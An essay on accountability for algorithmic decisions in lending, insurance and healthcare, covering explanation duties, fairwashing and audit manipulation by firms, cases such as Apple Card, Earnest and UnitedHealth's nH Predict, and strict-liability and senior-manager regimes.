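When a lender's own reviewers miss a mistake, the applicant needs someone who can make the lender answer for it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, but the definition also suits firms.

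The consequences may be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity. The forum doesn't have to impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failing and leave parliament to act on it. But Bovens thinks some consequence has to be possible, because otherwise the actor is only handing over information. Openness alone isn't accountability either, because it doesn't give anyone in particular the job of examining what is disclosed.

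A duty to explain makes a firm only partly answerable. A US lender must give a refused applicant its principal reasons, but the applicant can't make it answer further questions or reverse its decision. If she thinks the lender broke the law, she can complain to a regulator or sue for damages. The reasons she was given help her do that only if they include the fact that would show what the lender did wrong.

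### Describing a rule and defending it

Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that even a perfect description of a model's rule doesn't show why the rule is acceptable. People usually rely on intuition to judge that. A doctor who reads that a model links asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia knows at once that something is wrong. If the model had relied on skin cancer instead, the doctor couldn't have told whether this was a coincidence in the data or a discovery.

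People can also find an intuitive reason for almost anything. Selbst and Barocas discuss a model that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of photographs. While writing their article, they both remembered this finding but disagreed about which animal had been standing in the snow, and either version was convincing.

Some legal scholars would rather forbid rules that nobody can make sense of. One study found that employees who had installed a web browser that didn't come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. According to Selbst and Barocas, Pauline Kim thinks an employer shouldn't be allowed to use such a pattern if nobody can say why it holds and it disadvantages a protected group. Selbst and Barocas object that this would rule out strange but valid patterns, and finding patterns that people would miss is much of the reason for using machine learning.

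They want the law to also require the reasons for a model's design. A lender's developers choose whether to predict defaults or profits, which data to buy, and whether a loan officer reviews borderline cases. The lender could also use accurate predictions of default to find reliable borrowers in neglected areas and charge them more than their risk justifies, a wrong that people can recognize without inspecting the model.

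Under the proposal, developers would record these choices, the options they rejected and the effects they expected from each. A public agency might publish the record for comment, as US agencies do with environmental impact statements. A firm might keep its record private until a lawsuit or audit required disclosure.

The firm writes the record itself, and such a document can be worth very little, as the Nimrod safety case showed. Careful developers can also produce a bad rule in good faith, as shown by the patterns the pneumonia project missed. But a record made before any dispute commits the firm to an account that an investigator can later compare with what the model did. If a firm has to explain itself only after a complaint, it can choose whichever reasons look best by then.

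### A fair explanation of an unfair model

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) show in *Fairwashing* how a firm could do this systematically. They define fairwashing as promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values when it might not. The firm keeps its unfair model and shows the auditor a simple, readable imitation that looks fairer.

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for loans.

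| | Men | Women | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals by the real model | 300 | 200 | 20 points |
| Approvals by the rule in the explanation | 300 | 300 | None |

If the rule approves everyone the model approves, plus 100 more women, it agrees with the model on 900 of the 1,000 applicants. The firm can then truthfully tell an auditor that the rule is a 90 percent faithful explanation of the model. But the other 100 applicants are all women the model refused, so the explanation leaves out all of the model's unfairness.

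Aïvodji and colleagues wrote a program, LaundryML, that searches for such rules. It looks for short lists of if-then rules that minimise

(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Disagreement is the share of people for whom the list and the model give different answers, and unfairness is the gap between the two groups' rates of favourable outcomes. A higher β produces a fairer-looking list that may match the model less well. The program returns many lists, and the firm picks the most convenient one. On census records of 32,561 Americans and records of 6,167 offenders in Florida, the researchers found lists that matched unfair models closely but looked considerably fairer.

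A version of the program produces explanations for individuals. It searches for a rule that refuses the applicant, as the model did, but treats men and women with similar records more equally than the model does. The applicant can't tell from her own case that the explanation is misleading, because the rule gives the same decision she received.

The attack on LIME and SHAP required the firm to build a special model that made those methods produce misleading explanations, but here the firm can keep its model and choose the explanation. Any opaque model has many approximate descriptions, so a rule that a firm must provide "an explanation" leaves it a lot of choice. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, conclude that explanations of opaque models have very little value for lawmakers who want transparency. They would prefer lawmakers to openly address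 the possible loss of accuracy from using interpretable models.

### What an auditor needs to see

An auditor could expose the lender in the example without reading any explanation, by comparing the model's approval rates for men and women. The auditor would need the real decisions and each applicant's sex, or an estimate of it. But if the lender chooses which decisions to hand over, it can pick ones that make the model look fair. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) cites research in which a biased sample, published as proof of fairness, could fool auditors.

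A firm can also deceive an auditor who sends its model invented applications, if it can recognise them. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests in a similar way, because their software detected the test and made them run cleanly. Researchers exposed this by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows how few answers a firm would have to change. Suppose an auditor submits 500 applications from men and 500 from women, and tolerates a gap of 10 points between their approval rates. A lender whose real gap is 20 points can pass by approving 50 women it would normally refuse.

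One defence is to include some applications whose real outcomes the auditor already knows, perhaps because actual customers have shared their decision letters. If the firm changes *m* of *n* answers and can't tell which *k* applications are the checks, the chance of catching it is about

1 − (1 − *m* / *n*)ᵏ

If the auditor always notices a changed answer, 20 checks would catch a firm that changed 50 of 1,000 answers 64 percent of the time, and 60 checks would catch it about 95 percent of the time. A firm that changed fewer answers would be harder to catch, and *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* describes designing audits that withstand more advanced manipulation as an open problem.

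An investigator with legal powers can avoid much of this by taking the complete log of past decisions and the version of the model that made them. The firm would have made those decisions before it knew which ones anyone would examine. It could still falsify the log, but it would risk a penalty for tampering with evidence.

### Apple Card: a missing explanation and a statistical test

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit. They filed joint tax returns, and she had the better credit score. He said customer service staff could only blame the algorithm. Other couples reported similar gaps, and New York's Department of Financial Services began investigating Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card.

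The department published its findings in March 2021. It had interviewed people who complained, read the bank's records and analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York. It found no evidence that the bank had discriminated against women, either deliberately or through rules that put them at an unjustified disadvantage. In the individual cases, the bank could cite ordinary factors such as income, debt and missed payments. Couples who share their money can have very different credit records, for instance if one has mostly used a card in the other's name.

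An explanation at the start might have prevented some of these complaints, and the department criticised the bank's customer service and transparency. But the reasons for one woman's credit limit could not have shown whether the bank treated women fairly. The department answered that question with the statistical test and the bank's records. Outsiders have to take the answer partly on trust, because they can't rerun the analysis on private credit files.

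### Earnest: records that applicants never saw

Massachusetts reached a different result with the student lender Earnest, which agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million. The attorney general objected to Earnest's use of school default rates and alleged that it had automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status and had failed to test its models for unfair effects. The state also alleged that Earnest's refusal letters did not give accurate reasons.

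Refused students could hardly have discovered most of this. The explanations they received were part of the alleged wrongdoing and did little to reveal the rest of it. The state needed Earnest's internal records to learn what went into the model and which tests the company had skipped, and Massachusetts consumer law lets the attorney general demand documents before suing. Someone also had to compare groups of applicants to connect the school default rate with race.

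Earnest agreed to test its models, document its oversight of them and report to the attorney general. These terms provide the questioning and possible consequences that Bovens requires. But because the company settled, no court examined the state's evidence or decided how large a difference between groups must be before a lender has to justify it.

### UnitedHealth: who made the decision?

UnitedHealth's nH Predict tool predicts how long older Americans recovering from serious illness or injury will need care, for example in a nursing home, by comparing them with past patients. Families sued in November 2023, alleging that the insurer used these predictions to cut off payment against doctors' advice. One patient, Gene Lokken, broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his care after a few weeks, and his family paid for about a year until he died. The company says the tool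 is only a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions.

The complaint says that more than 90 percent of the denials patients appealed were reversed, and calls this the tool's error rate. But it also says that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. If 10,000 patients were denied care and 20 appealed, 18 reversals would show that 18 denials were wrong but give little evidence about the other 9,980, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. To estimate the real error rate, independent doctors would have to review a random sample of all denials.

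Patients receive notices when their coverage ends. A notice may say that a patient no longer needs skilled care without revealing whether an employee reached that view independently or followed a predicted discharge date. According to the complaint, the company refused to show patients and doctors the tool's reports because it considered them proprietary.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims, largely because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. The judge let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's own policy documents said that doctors and other clinical staff made coverage decisions, so the court could consider whether the company had kept that promise and didn't need to judge the tool's accuracy. The ruling didn't decide whether UnitedHealth had broken the promise.

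To win these claims, the families therefore need records of what employees did with nH Predict's predictions, not an explanation of how it works. The records might show, for example, how often employees departed from the predictions and what happened to those who did. Because the case is continuing, the families' lawyers can demand such records.

A US Senate subcommittee obtained some internal documents from UnitedHealth and two other insurers, and reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022. The rise doesn't prove that the tool caused wrongful denials, but no explanation given to a single patient could have revealed the increase.

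### Rent records and the same problem in new data

Lenders are now adding other kinds of data to their models. In November 2026, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending (PYMNTS, *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026). A refusal letter could accurately give "length of employment" as the reason without showing whether the lender had checked how using that measure affects people who left work to care for children.

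PYMNTS adds that a borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained her rent record. If the record came in a consumer report, the lender must name the company that supplied it, and she can ask that company to correct mistakes. If she supplied the record herself, there may be no such company. Neither route lets her find out how the model treats other renters.

That leaves the comparison to regulators, but in July 2025 the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for rules that disadvantage a protected group without any intent to discriminate. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, complains that the agency's new AI framework also leaves out fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026)).

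### Making someone pay or answer without explaining the model

A legislature can also make a firm responsible for harm whether or not anyone understands its model. Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove that the firm was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies this rule to software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim still has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it could help a patient injured by a faulty diagnosis but not a borrower who was wrongly refused a loan.

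British law goes further for self-driving cars. If a car authorised to drive itself injures someone while doing so, its insurer must compensate them and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. An injured pedestrian has to show that the car caused the accident, but not which part of the software failed. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also makes a company answerable for how the car drives. The regulator can fine the company or withdraw its authorisation, and the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the car's driving.

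British banks must name the senior managers responsible for particular parts of the business. If something goes wrong in a manager's area, regulators can penalise that person for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't use their accounts. In 2023 a regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to make sure the bank supervised its supplier properly. The regulator had to examine what he had done to check the supplier's readiness, which is easier to judge than the inside of a neural network.

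### Why liability might find more faults

The argument for these routes is that the firm can usually investigate its model more cheaply than anyone else, and liability gives it a reason to look for faults nobody has complained about. Suppose a fault in a hospital triage model would injure five patients, at a cost of $200,000 each. A firm that expects to compensate all five has reason to spend up to $1 million finding and fixing it. The firm can use any method that works, including explanations, outside tests or a simpler model. A duty to explain gives it a reason to spend on explanations, even if another method would find more faults.

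But the firm will spend that much only if it expects the victims to win. If just one in five can prove a case, the expected cost falls to $200,000. Many victims never learn that a model was involved, and others can't show that it caused their harm.

Even good statistics may not be enough to prove an individual claim. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients with an illness die despite proper care, and a faulty model raises the number to 130. The fault has killed 30 people, but if nothing distinguishes their cases from the other 100, the chance that it caused any particular death is 30 / 130, or 23 percent. A court that requires proof that the fault more likely than not caused each death would reject all 130 claims. A regulator could act on the total, because it doesn't have to identify the 30.

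A log of what the model recommended and whether the doctor followed it could strengthen a victim's case. If the model sent a patient to the back of the queue when it should have sent her to the front, her family has much stronger evidence than the average provides. A reliable explanation of that recommendation might show whether the fault caused it. Liability therefore reduces the need for explanations but doesn't remove it.

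It also gives firms a reason not to test their models too closely, because a test that reveals a fault can become evidence against them. The EU directive partly addresses this by letting a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence and requiring the court to presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that the claim is likely to be true. The company may then try to rebut the presumption. These rules can't supply the results of a test the company never ran, so regulators also need the power to require testing before anyone is hurt.
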